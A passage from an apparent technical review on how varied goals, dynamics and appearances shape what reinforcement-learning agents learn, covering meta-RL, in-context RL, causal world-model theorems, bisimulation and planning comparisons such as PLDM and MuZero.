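Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already shown how an agent could produce this pattern without looking ahead. They simplified the two-step task so that choosing A leads to stage *a*, and choosing B to stage *b*, on 80 per cent of trials. One stage gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swap from time to time.

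A reward at *a* is therefore a sign that A is the right choice next time, however the agent got to *a*. One of their simulated agents, called *reward-as-cue*, learns this habit. It chooses A after a reward at *a* and B after a reward at *b*, and does the opposite after no reward. It switches after a rewarded rare transition, just as a planner would, but only the latest trial affects its choice, so an analysis of several past trials distinguishes it from a planner.

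Their *latent-state* agent is harder to distinguish from a planner, because older trials affect its choices with gradually declining weight, much as they do a planner's. It tracks the probability that *a* is currently the better stage. If this starts at 0.5, one reward at *a* raises it to 0.8, and a second raises it to $0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94$, ignoring the small chance of a swap between trials. The agent then applies a fixed rule, "A if *a* is probably better, otherwise B", so it identifies a hidden quantity but never predicts where A will lead.

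Training on reward would not favour the planner over the latent-state agent. With the best settings, Akam and colleagues' planner earned a reward on 64.9 per cent of trials in the simplified task, compared with 59.4 per cent for a simple cached learner. The latent-state agent did not differ significantly from the planner.

The conference poster *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (Ji-An and Mattar, 2022) tested the two explanations on trained networks. Both a planner and a latent-state agent fitted the networks' behaviour well overall. But only the latent-state agent's trial-by-trial predictions agreed with the probabilities the networks assigned to each action, and the networks' internal activity moved closer to the latent-state form with more training. This is the best evidence on what these networks learn in this task, and it suggests that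 the model-based pattern came from a sophisticated habit.

Hidden changes in dynamics make the habit less useful. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the transitions sometimes reverse, so that A usually leads to *b*. A reward at *a* then no longer identifies the right first choice, but a planner that keeps its model up to date can still find it. This is a good control for animals that have to discover the task as they go, but it is less conclusive for a network trained through thousands of reversals. The network could track two hidden facts instead of one and store the right choice for each of the four combinations. Storing the choices becomes impractical only if the worlds differ in many more ways.

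### Thousands of random worlds

*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) went a long way in that direction. *In-context reinforcement learning* is the current name for fast adaptation by a sequence model. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) describes this adaptation as taking place entirely in the model's context, its record of recent inputs. Wang, Shao and colleagues built a generator, AnyMDP, that draws both the transition probabilities and the rewards of each world at random. It also makes the most valuable states hard to reach by chance, so an agent has to explore in a directed way.

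Their network, OmniRL, trained on 6 billion steps from worlds with 16 to 128 states and five actions. In new worlds with 64 states, it closed 91 per cent of the gap between random and perfect play after about 7,700 steps. Q-learning, a standard method that caches values, closed 84 per cent and needed 1.1 million steps. OmniRL could also control a simplified pendulum, a task it had not trained on. It scored 90.5 per cent under weak gravity but 73.4 per cent under Earth's, where the standard algorithm PPO reached 98.3 per cent with more than five times as many steps.

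The researchers also varied the number of training worlds, all with 16 states, while keeping the number of recorded sequences at 128,000. The gain in the table is the percentage by which experience of a world reduced the network's error in predicting the best action in that world.

| Training worlds | Best gain, familiar worlds | Best gain, new worlds | Steps to reach 80% in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
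| 100 | over 81.0 | 17.9 | not reached |
| 1,000 | over 65.4 | 38.0 | not reached |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6 | 84.4 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5 | at least 84.8 | 5,100 |

In worlds from its training set, the network needed 880 steps to reach an 80 per cent gain when trained on 100 worlds, but 5,200 when trained on 128,000. With the larger set, it seems to have worked out each world from scratch rather than recalling it. A world with 16 states and five actions has 80 state-action pairs, so 5,200 steps allow about 65 tries of each.

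The kind of training world mattered as well as the number. Wang, Shao and colleagues also trained the same network on worlds from Garnet, an older generator that makes states easier to reach by chance. The Garnet-trained network scored only 47 per cent in AnyMDP worlds with 64 states, while the AnyMDP-trained network scored 80 per cent in Garnet worlds of that size.

These results are strong evidence for fast adaptation but little evidence about whether the network plans. At each step, OmniRL learned to copy the action of an *oracle*, a policy that the researchers computed by running a standard planning algorithm on the true transitions and rewards. The network could have learned to build a model of each world and plan with it, or to update something like cached values in its activity, and either would explain its scores. A revaluation test after the network has adapted to a world would help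 distinguish the two. The experiment also can't separate the effects of goal variation from those of dynamics variation, because the rewards and the transitions both changed from world to world.

Another drawback of copying an oracle is that it doesn't teach a network to test deliberately. In the slippery-floor example, the oracle knows $\theta$, so it never scuffs. It runs on rough floors and walks on slippery ones. A network that copies it without knowing the floor will learn to give running and walking equal probability. With the altered payoffs this earns 6 on average, less than always walking and much less than the 11.5 from testing first. OmniRL can still discover a lot, because random choices also produce information, but deliberate tests have to come from training that rewards them.

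Reward over several episodes can do this, since an early test can lead to higher reward later. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. Each new episode returns the agent to a starting state but keeps the same transitions and rewards, and the agent retains the transcript of every earlier episode. It can make a mistake in the first episode, read what happened and choose differently in the second. As with AnyMDP, the information it carries over can concern the goal, the dynamics or both.

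*ICR-RL* (2025) criticises OmniRL for depending on massive specialised training and for handling only discrete worlds. Wang, Shao and colleagues acknowledge the second limit, which is serious for robots because their positions and speeds vary continuously.

### Recognizing a world or learning one

The change between 1,000 and 10,000 training worlds fits a distinction that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw in *Context and Diversity Matter*. In *environment recognition*, the network's weights hold a separate model of each training world, and the network uses recent experience only to choose among them. In *environment learning*, the network bases its predictions directly on recent experience.

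Suppose an agent is trained only on the original maze and on the maze with its corridors swapped. It can work out which maze it is in by going down one corridor. If a caretaker then makes both corridors lead to room B, an agent that relies on recognition will choose whichever familiar maze fits better, and it will keep making mistakes however long it explores. An agent that learns each new environment can record that both corridors lead to B, but it has to try everything at least once.

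Wang, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the prediction error for each method. With $T$ steps of experience and $|\mathcal{E}|$ training worlds, the limits have the form

$$\text{recognition: } \min\!\left[\frac{c\,(|\mathcal{E}| - 1)}{\sqrt{T}},\, D\right] + B, \qquad \text{learning: } \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O||S||A|\,\log(4|O|/\epsilon)}{T}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $D$ is the largest difference between any two training worlds, and $B$ is the difference between the new world and the training world most like it. The numbers of observations, states and actions are $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$. The limit for learning holds with probability $1 - \epsilon$ once $T$ is large enough. More experience shrinks every term except $B$. More training worlds make recognition harder but don't affect learning, which is slower in a more complicated world.

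The limits are more useful for showing these trends than for their values. For a world with six fully visible states and two actions, the second formula guarantees an error below 0.1 (with 95 per cent confidence) only after about 89,000 steps. In a maze with no randomness, however, an agent could record every transition after trying each action once in each state.

Wang, Chen and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of cart-poles with hidden gravity, masses and pole lengths. A network trained on four cart-poles predicted those four well and others badly. One trained on 8,000 generalized much better, but needed more than ten steps of experience before it overtook the first. Training on sixteen cart-poles from a wide range of hidden values worked about as well as training on 8,000 from a narrow range, and both worked much less well than training on 8,000 from the wide range. An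 early version of the four-cart-pole network predicted unfamiliar cart-poles much better than the final version, which suggests that the network relied on recent experience until it had memorized the four in its weights.

They found a similar contrast in mazes that a network could see only from the inside. They trained one network on long recordings from 128 mazes and another on the same number of frames from 32,000 mazes, then measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the predicted images, where higher is better. After 10,000 frames in a familiar maze, the first network scored 26.0 and the second 25.1. In a new maze, the scores were 21.5 and 24.7. When the researchers shuffled some of the earlier images, the second network's predictions worsened more, as one would expect if it was learning the maze from those images.

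These networks predict but have no policy. They show that a network trained with enough hidden variation can learn to build a world model as it runs, rather than only store one. Planning would also require a search procedure, which a designer could add, as Lee and colleagues did, or training would have to produce.

### What an agent must know to handle every shift

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent of any design must have learned an approximate causal model if it does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment.

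A *causal model* here consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An *intervention* sets or alters a variable from outside, for example by making a pipe leak. The model predicts how this changes the variable's direct and indirect effects. *Regret* is the expected reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

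Suppose a robot chooses between smooth and studded tyres before it sets out. Smooth tyres earn 1 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, and studded tyres do the reverse. A leaking pipe wets the floor with probability $p = 0.8$, but an examiner doesn't know $p$. She tells the robot that she will make the pipe leak with probability $q$ and otherwise dry the floor herself. The floor is then wet with probability $qp$, so a perfect robot changes to studded tyres when $qp$ passes one half. She raises $q$ from zero, sees the robot change at $q = 0.625$, and concludes that $p = 1/(2 \times 0.625) = 0.8$.

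This reveals a causal link, not just a correlation. If cold weather caused both leaks and wet floors, the two would still tend to occur together, but forcing the pipe to leak would not wet the floor, so a competent robot would respond differently to the same offers. Richens and Everitt's proof uses mixtures of interventions in this way to recover the whole graph and its probabilities, including those of variables the agent never observes, as long as they affect the reward.

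An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate of $p$. The expected rewards of the two tyres differ by $|2qp - 1|$, so a robot with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch tyres at any $q$ between 0.594 and 0.656, and the examiner's estimate of $p$ would fall between 0.76 and 0.84. In the theorem, too, the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

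The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed. The robot hears the examiner's offer before it chooses. This makes its job easier, so the assumption strengthens the result. An agent that copes without being told could always ignore the information, and it needs at least as much knowledge.
- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment. Tyres don't wet the floor. This excludes the maze and most of the other tasks in which an agent's moves change its situation. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them, but they haven't proved it.
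- The agent has low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, and under mixtures of them. Training that varies only friction comes nowhere near this, though it may still teach part of the model.
- The reward function is known and stays fixed, and the best decision depends on the environment. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments, where a variable can change without affecting expected reward.

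The agent must also do well in the changed environment without being retrained there. A network like OmniRL can have high regret during the 5,000 steps it spends learning a new environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that its weights contain a model of that environment beforehand, and they may contain only a way of learning one.

### New environments compared with new goals

A good causal model lets an agent find a good policy for any goal that depends on the same variables. So an agent that handles every change of environment for a single goal has the knowledge it needs for other goals. Richens and colleagues, whose theorem recovers transition probabilities from an agent competent at many goals, argue that the reverse is false and that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals.

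Their argument relies on two variables that change in the same time step. Suppose that pressing a button either lights a lamp and unlocks a door or does neither, with equal probability. An agent that knows these joint probabilities can plan for any goal involving the lamp and the door. It doesn't need to know whether current from the lamp releases the lock or the lock switches on the lamp, because both arrangements have the same transition function.

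Now a caretaker fixes the lamp permanently on and tells the agent. If the lamp controls the lock, the door is always open, but if the lock controls the lamp, pressing the button still opens the door only half the time. The best action may differ between the two cases, so being told about the shift doesn't help unless the agent also knows which way the influence runs. Its old goals didn't require it to know that.

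The argument is convincing for this kind of example, but it combines two theorems with different settings. The theorem about goals covers agents that act repeatedly and change the world, while the theorem about environments covers a single decision that does not affect the world. No theorem yet compares the two within one setting. The extra knowledge also depends on how finely time is divided. If the agent could see the lamp light up a moment before the lock opened, the transition function would contain some of the missing information. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge a transition function already provides.

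"Strictly more" also applies to the full range of goals and the full range of shifts. An agent that only has to cope with swapped corridors needs to learn much less than one that has to pursue every possible sequence of exits. So training on varied dynamics doesn't automatically teach an agent more than training on varied goals.

As with goals, an agent can have the knowledge without planning. The robot with two sets of tyres could pass the examiner's test by comparing $q$ with a stored value of 0.625.

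## Changes in appearance: invariance, and the case where it is not enough

A floor can become slippery without looking different, or be repainted and stay as rough as before. An agent that crossed the floor well before it was repainted still knows how to cross it, and only has to recognise it.

### One problem behind many pictures

In pure appearance variation, only the *observation function* $O_c(o \mid s)$, the probability of seeing $o$ in state $s$, depends on the context $c$. An agent without memory follows a rule $\pi(a \mid o)$. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, point out that each appearance turns this rule into a policy over the underlying states:

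$$\pi_c(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_c(o \mid s).$$

They prove that the agent moves through the world exactly as if it saw the states directly and followed $\pi_c$. So if repainting lowers the reward, the whole drop comes from the agent acting differently in the same states.

The simplest way to handle changes in appearance is to use an encoder $f$ that maps every picture of a state to the same internal code, followed by whatever policy the task already required. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, once an agent has a good encoder, the problem has only as many states as the hidden world, however many pictures there are. In Sokoban, the policy that follows the encoder may have to plan, but varying the game's appearance gives it no further reason to.

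A perfect encoder exists if no observation can come from two different states. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019) named problems of this type *block MDPs*, because the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each state. When appearances vary, the blocks have to stay separate across all contexts:

$$O_c(o \mid s) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ O_{c'}(o \mid s') > 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad s = s'.$$

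Under this condition, one memoryless policy is optimal in every variant, as the principle of unchanged optimality requires. (States that share a best action can overlap without harm.)

The condition can easily fail even when buildings differ only in paint colour. Suppose room B has a second door that leads to exit X, so that the first door is best in room A and the second is best in room B. In one building A is blue and B is green, and in another the colours are swapped. The first door is then best in the blue room of one building and the second door in the blue room of the other, so no memoryless policy can be right in both. An agent that remembers turning left at S knows that it is in A, whatever the colour.

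The cases differ in whether the current observation is enough to identify the state. Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, call a problem *m-step decodable* if the last $m$ observations, with the actions between them, identify the state. A problem with $m = 1$ is a block MDP and needs no memory. The two painted buildings have $m = 2$, and so might a robot with a camera, since one image shows where the robot is but not how fast it is moving. They prove that, in the worst case, the experience needed to learn a good policy grows at least as fast as $A^m$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With four actions, each extra step of memory can quadruple the experience needed.

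### Training a network to ignore the paint

Even if one policy works for every appearance, training may not find it. Irpan and Song note that a policy can earn the highest possible reward in training and still fail on new variants, for example by relying on background details that happen to correlate with progress through a level.

Cherepanov and colleagues measured how much a change in appearance hurts performance in a simple two-dimensional platform game. They trained a standard network with PPO on one appearance, then tested it on another with the same physics and rewards. The table gives average success rates over 34 pairs of appearances, with ten training runs for each.

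| What changed | Training appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own look | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Extra characters or shapes | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Lighting | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Image filters, such as hue or noise | 0.83 | 0.11 |

These numbers overstate the network's performance, because they use the best result it reached at any point in training. Under the filters it still travelled nearly as far as before, but it rarely finished. A policy that ignores the screen and always presses "right" and "jump" finishes 59 per cent of the time, though penalties for jumping leave it with a very poor score. That policy is perfectly invariant, so invariance is useful only when the policy also performs well.

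Training on more varied backgrounds helped a great deal. A network trained on a black background lost 92 per cent of its success on a purple one. One trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19 per cent on three new colours, and one trained on three photographs lost nothing on a fourth. A network trained on a single photograph lost only 10 per cent, perhaps because the picture scrolls as the agent moves, which provides some variety.

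*Image augmentation* produces variety without a new environment. The trainer edits each image at random and trains the network to treat the edited and original versions alike. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses two common edits. Random overlay blends the image with a photograph of an unrelated scene, and random convolution passes it through a filter with random weights, which preserves shapes but changes textures. In the notation of *DeGuV* (2025), the aim is $f(s) = f(\bar{s})$, where $\bar{s}$ is the edited version of $s$. *DeGuV* also warns that the network needs more experience to learn because the edits enlarge the set of inputs it has to handle.

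Augmentation also requires the trainer to know which edits are harmless. In the platform game, covering random patches of the image with colour improved results in seven of the eight hardest settings, although large gaps remained. Cropping and resizing the image prevented the network from learning the game at all, as did three established methods, CURL, DrQ and SVEA. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute these failures to edits that move objects on the screen, because the timing of a jump depends on exactly where the cliff appears. Such an edit changes the best action, so a network trained to ignore it loses information it needs.

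*Visual randomization* serves the same purpose inside a simulator by drawing new textures, lights and camera positions, much as engineers randomize masses and frictions. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) criticises earlier work on robot arms for moving the camera only slightly or between a few fixed positions. *VIGOR* (2026), which tests agents that learn a model of their world, also includes camera position among its seven kinds of visual change. Irpan and Song observe an additional problem for such agents, which is that a model trained to predict whole images may devote its capacity to textures and backgrounds. They recommend predicting the underlying state instead.

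### Grouping states by what follows from them

*Bisimulation* is an attempt to discover which differences matter instead of relying on the trainer to know. Two observations are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to observations that are themselves bisimilar. Exact matches are rare in practice, so researchers since 2004 have used a distance. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, give the general form for an agent that follows a particular policy:

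$$d(x_1, x_2) = c_R\,\big|r(x_1) - r(x_2)\big| + c_T\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1),\, P(\cdot \mid x_2)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the expected immediate reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next observation, and $c_R$ and $c_T$ are weights. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by matching the possible successors of $x_1$ with those of $x_2$. Since $d$ appears on both sides, one starts from a guess and recomputes it until it stops changing. Training then adjusts the encoder until distances between its codes match $d$.

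In the original maze, the rewards are 10 at X, 1 at Y and 0 at Z. We set $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = 0.9$. The exits end the episode, so $d(X, Y)$ is the difference in reward, 9. In room A, the policy takes the first door, which leads to X. A blue A and a yellow A both give no reward and lead to X, so the distance between them is 0 and they should share a code. Room B also gives no reward, but it leads to Y, so A and B are $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ apart.

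This works because the policy already ignores the paint. Suppose instead that the policy takes the second door when the walls are yellow. The yellow A now leads to Z, which puts it $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ away from the blue A, further than a different room. Luo and colleagues prove that the older distance, which compares observations action by action, filters out irrelevant noise perfectly. But it is hard to compute at scale, and the versions people use follow the current policy and guarantee this only if that policy ignores the noise.

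The opposite error is also possible. Suppose room C mirrors A, with X behind its second door. A policy that picks doors at random reaches X half the time and Z half the time from either room, so the distance between the rooms is 0 even though they need different doors. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure to distinguish situations, which they attribute to how the usual distance defines the reward gap. Their revised distance compares pairs of states and actions and adjusts the two weights during training.

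Luo and colleagues tested five of these methods on simulated robots in 370 combinations of task and distraction. The distance itself contributed little. The best method on tasks without images owed much of its success to normalization, which keeps the encoder's outputs on a steady scale, and *self-prediction*, which trains the encoder so that its present code and the action predict its next code. DeepMDP, an older method that uses self-prediction but no bisimulation distance, did about as well once the researchers added normalization. On one hard task, its score rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. Encoders trained on the distance alone filtered out noise less well than those trained on self-prediction, and combining the two generally brought no improvement.

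Self-prediction trains a small world model, so a changing appearance can make a world model useful even to an agent that never plans. The agents in these experiments chose their actions with a learned policy and used the model only to shape the encoder.

Like value equivalence, bisimulation keeps only the information relevant to the current goal. If only X is rewarded, the bisimulation distance between Y and Z is 0, which pushes the encoder to represent them identically. Varying the goal has the opposite effect and pushes the encoder to distinguish them.

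### Inputs that change meaning every episode

Adding seven shapes identical to the agent cut success in the platform game by 92 per cent. The network received one frame at a time, and a single frame may not show which of the eight shapes is the agent, so the drop may not be a failure of invariance. With memory, the network could identify the agent by pressing a key and checking which shape responds.

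Researchers have created this difficulty by scrambling the inputs. In CartPole, the standard pole-balancing task, the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. If their order is shuffled before each episode, the list (0, 0, 0.1, 0) could mean a tilted pole in one episode and an off-centre cart in the next, so no fixed encoder can interpret it correctly in both. But the order stays the same throughout an episode, and the agent can work it out by pushing the cart and seeing which numbers change. There are only 24 orders, so a network could still store a policy for each. If each episode instead uses a new random matrix, which makes every input a different mixture of all four numbers, the number of variants is unlimited.

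Experimenters often scramble the actions as well, so that "left" may push the cart right. Strictly speaking, this is hidden dynamics variation, because the best action in a given state changes. But it also calls for fast adaptation.

An ordinary network has no reason to learn this way if the order of its inputs and actions never changes in training. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two levers where the first nearly always pays more. A recurrent network trained on such problems learns to pull the first lever whatever happens, which is the best policy until someone swaps the levers. Their own agent replaces each connection between an input and an output with a copy of one small recurrent network. The copies share the same weights, so the weights can't favour a particular input or lever, and the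 copies differ only through experience. When Kirsch and colleagues shuffled the observations and actions of CartPole and two similar tasks, this agent relearned the order, while the ordinary network failed.

The alternative is to leave the network alone and scramble the training data. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, did this with pictures of handwritten digits. Each task mixed the pixels with its own random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer saw a series of scrambled pictures with their labels and had to predict the label of the next one, without any change to its weights. They found three stages as they increased the number of tasks:

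- With few tasks, the transformer memorized them all, and further examples didn't improve its answers.
- With more, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it faced, but gained nothing from them on new tasks.
- From about 8,192 tasks, it learned new scrambles from the examples alone.

After training only on scrambled digits, the transformer could also learn to classify pictures of clothing. It got 62 per cent right after 99 examples, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The change from the second stage to the third resembles one that Wang, Chen and colleagues later found with cart-poles and mazes, from recognizing a world to learning one.

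Variety alone wasn't enough. Across different types of network, the size of the memory a network could use while running was the best predictor of success, better than the number of weights. Training also stalled, in one case for about 35,000 steps, before the network began to learn from examples. Using one fixed shuffle of the labels for part of each batch removed the delay, apparently because the network could start by memorizing something. As with the easy Sokoban levels, a network seems to need some early success before it can develop the general method.

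The approach extends from classifying digits to control. *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave agents 16 attempts at a version of CartPole under each new scramble of observations and actions, and the agents improved from one attempt to the next. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) recorded PPO as it learned various tasks, scrambled the recordings, and trained a transformer to continue them. They skipped some of PPO's updates so that the transformer would learn to improve faster than PPO had. They called their results on unfamiliar environments early. Without scrambling, this kind of imitation is brittle, and *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) reports that performance drops when the actions change meaning. To fix this, the paper represents each action by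 a random vector, so the network has to find out what the action does.

The choice of scramble also matters. In *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025) built each episode's matrix by multiplying several matrices from a small shared set, so different scrambles had parts in common. Agents trained this way generalized better than agents trained on unrelated scrambles.

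All of this is evidence for fast adaptation, but it doesn't show planning. Looking ahead helps little in tasks like balancing a pole.

### New contents in a familiar arrangement

Scrambling destroys the meaning of every input. In a more natural case, the scenes change but the connections between places stay the same. Cities built on a grid have different shops, but in all of them a walk of one block east, south, west and north ends where it started. A learner in a new city can't tell where it is from seeing a bakery, so the present observation doesn't identify the state. The learner can still use what it knows about grids.

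Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, built a network that does this, named partly after the psychologist who studied latent learning. The network moves around a graph and sees only the object at its current position and the action it has just taken. Its task is to predict the next object. Training covers many graphs with the same kind of structure but different objects. The network keeps three things apart:

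- a *structural code* $g$, which represents its position in the abstract arrangement,
- a *sensory code* $x$, which represents the object it sees,
- a *memory* $p$, which binds the two together.

In simplified form, after action $a_t$ it computes

$$g_t = \phi(W_{a_t}\, g_{t-1}), \qquad p_t = g_t\, x_t^{\top},$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The weights $W$ change slowly, during training, and every environment shares them. They hold the rules of the arrangement, such as what "north" does to a position. The memories go into a separate set of weights $M$, which change at every step and hold what is where in the present environment.

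Suppose the network starts at a motorbike, goes east to a book, south to a table and west to a chair. If it then goes north, the four moves cancel out and $g$ returns to its starting value. That value retrieves the first memory from $M$, and the network predicts the motorbike, although it has never travelled from the chair to the motorbike. Small errors in $g$ build up over a long walk, so the network also uses the object in front of it to recall where it has seen something similar.

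A learner with the structural code can infer every link once it has visited every place, whereas a learner without the code would have to try each link. In an illustrative graph from Whittington and colleagues, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links. After training, the model's accuracy followed the share of places it had visited, not the share of links. The same design also handled family trees. Given that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, it could infer that Fran is Bob's niece.

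Whittington and colleagues compared the network with recordings from rodents. Its structural units came to resemble grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points and keep their pattern from one enclosure to another. Its memory units resembled place cells, which fire at particular spots that shift when the surroundings change. If the brain works like the network, a place cell's firing spot should tend to shift to where the same grid cells are active, rather than at random as most researchers had thought. Two sets of recordings, from seven rats and four mice, were consistent with this. The correlations were modest, at 0.32 and 0.27, but close to the 0.31 found in the network. This supports the idea that the brain separates structure from content, though other learning procedures could produce the same separation.

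The slow weights are a reusable world model in the full sense, because they predict where an action leads in a place the network has never seen. The network learned these weights in training, but Whittington and colleagues designed its division into structure, content and memory. They also trained and tested it on graphs of the same kind, so a network trained on grids would have to be retrained from scratch on a family tree. The network has no goals and chooses no actions. An agent could plan with it by feeding in imagined moves and comparing the objects it predicts, but the network was trained only to predict the next object, which didn't require planning.

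## Direct comparisons of new goals, new worlds and new surfaces

A designer could add a planner to Whittington and colleagues' network, which lacks one, and measure how much the planner helps. Several teams have run this kind of experiment on agents that learn a model of their world, and a few have tested more than one kind of change on the same agents. Their results are good evidence about which changes make planning useful in small tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether training would produce a planner if none were built in.

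### The same maze, then unseen mazes

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods that learn from recordings of movement without rewards. Five have no planner, and four of these (GCBC, CRL, GCIQL and HIQL) learn goal-conditioned policies. The fifth, HILP, gives each state a code so that the distance between two codes matches the number of steps between their states, and learns to move in any direction through the space of codes.

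The sixth method, PLDM, has a planner that its designers wrote. An encoder $h$ turns each picture of the world into a code, and a predictor $f$ takes a code and an action and predicts the next code. Training adjusts both until the predicted codes match the codes of the pictures that actually followed. Extra terms in the training loss stop the encoder from giving every picture the same code, which would make prediction trivial. To reach the place shown in a goal picture $s_g$, the planner tries out many sequences of $H$ actions and favours those with the lowest cost,

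$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big\lVert h(s_g) - \hat{z}_t \big\rVert, \qquad \hat{z}_t = f(\hat{z}_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \quad \hat{z}_0 = h(s_0).$$

It carries out the beginning of the best plan, looks at the result and plans again.

The mazes were 4 × 4 grids seen from above, and the recordings contained only random movement. When training and testing used one fixed maze with varied goals, all six methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time. Sobal and colleagues then used a total of one million recorded steps, whether these came from 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, and tested the agents in unseen mazes. Only PLDM reliably reached its goals there, even after training on just five mazes. The other methods did worse the more a test maze differed from the nearest training maze.

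The planner had no advantage when goals varied in a known maze, but it had a large one when the layouts were new. Some of that advantage may come from the predictor's design. In the mazes, the predictor applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, so what it learns about a wall in one corner holds for walls everywhere. A policy can't reuse its experience as easily, because the best way around a wall depends on the rest of the maze.

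Sobal and colleagues also tested the methods in two rooms joined by a door that never moved. With three million steps of good recordings, planning was a disadvantage. PLDM reached 79.6 per cent of its goals, while the methods without a planner reached between 86.0 per cent (GCBC) and 100 per cent (HILP). Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM gains less from recordings of skilful movement because it learns only how the world responds to actions. When no recording passed through the door, PLDM fell to 34.4 per cent and the four goal-conditioned methods fell to between 8.4 and 26.3 per cent. HILP still reached every goal, so an agent can join pieces of experience into a new route without a planner. PLDM was best when data were scarce, and succeeded almost half the time with only a few thousand steps.

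The same agents then faced a new kind of goal in the same two rooms, avoiding a pursuer for 100 steps. Only HILP and PLDM could be tested, without further training, because goal-conditioned policies can only head for places. The researchers reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so that its planner looked for actions that would take the agent far from the pursuer, and reversed HILP's direction of travel. PLDM escaped more often and kept a greater distance, although HILP had been perfect at reaching places. This may be because moving directly away from a pursuer can lead into a corner, which a planner can predict. A fixed world can therefore reward planning too, if the new goal is different enough from the old ones.

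Planning with PLDM also took about 100 times as long as running GCIQL, at 13.4 seconds per 200-step episode compared with 0.12 seconds. Both environments contain only a point moving between walls, so the results may not carry over to robots.

### Unseen game levels and unfamiliar robot tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, made a similar comparison between MuZero, which learns its own model and has a built-in tree search, and a Q-learning agent, which learned cached values with the same network architecture but no model. Both agents trained on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and then played new levels. The levels differed in both layout and appearance, so this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

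The Q-learning agent averaged 0.36 on new levels and MuZero averaged 0.50, where 1 is the highest possible score. Most of this gain did not require planning. When the researchers made the Q-learning agent learn a model as well, without using it to plan, its score rose to 0.45 because learning to predict improved the network's internal representation of the game. Planning accounts for at most the remaining 0.05, and the paper defines planning to include using the model to compute training targets as well as to choose moves.

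MuZero's model learns to predict only rewards, values and actions, which are all a planner needs according to the value equivalence principle. The score rose to 0.64 when Anand and colleagues also trained the model to predict its own future codes, and training it to reconstruct the picture gave 0.57. In one game, the ordinary model lost track of the player's position a few steps into the future, while the model that reconstructed pictures did not. Training on rewards alone seems to be a poor way for a model to learn even the facts that matter for reward.

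These extra predictions barely helped agents trained on only ten levels, but helped a lot for those trained on 100 or more. This is direct evidence that variety makes a fuller world model worth learning, although it doesn't show which part of the variety was responsible.

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain why planning added so little when the agent chose actions. The study switched MuZero's search on and off for different purposes in eight tasks, including Sokoban and a small version of Go. Scores were scaled so that random play was 0 and the full agent was 100. A version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Deeper search raised this to 68.5 when the agent used it only to compute training targets, and to 66.7 when it used it only to pick actions during training. Hamrick and colleagues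 conclude that planning is most useful while the agent is learning. They also found that planning with a good model can make up for small differences between training and test, but that planning alone does not produce strong generalization.

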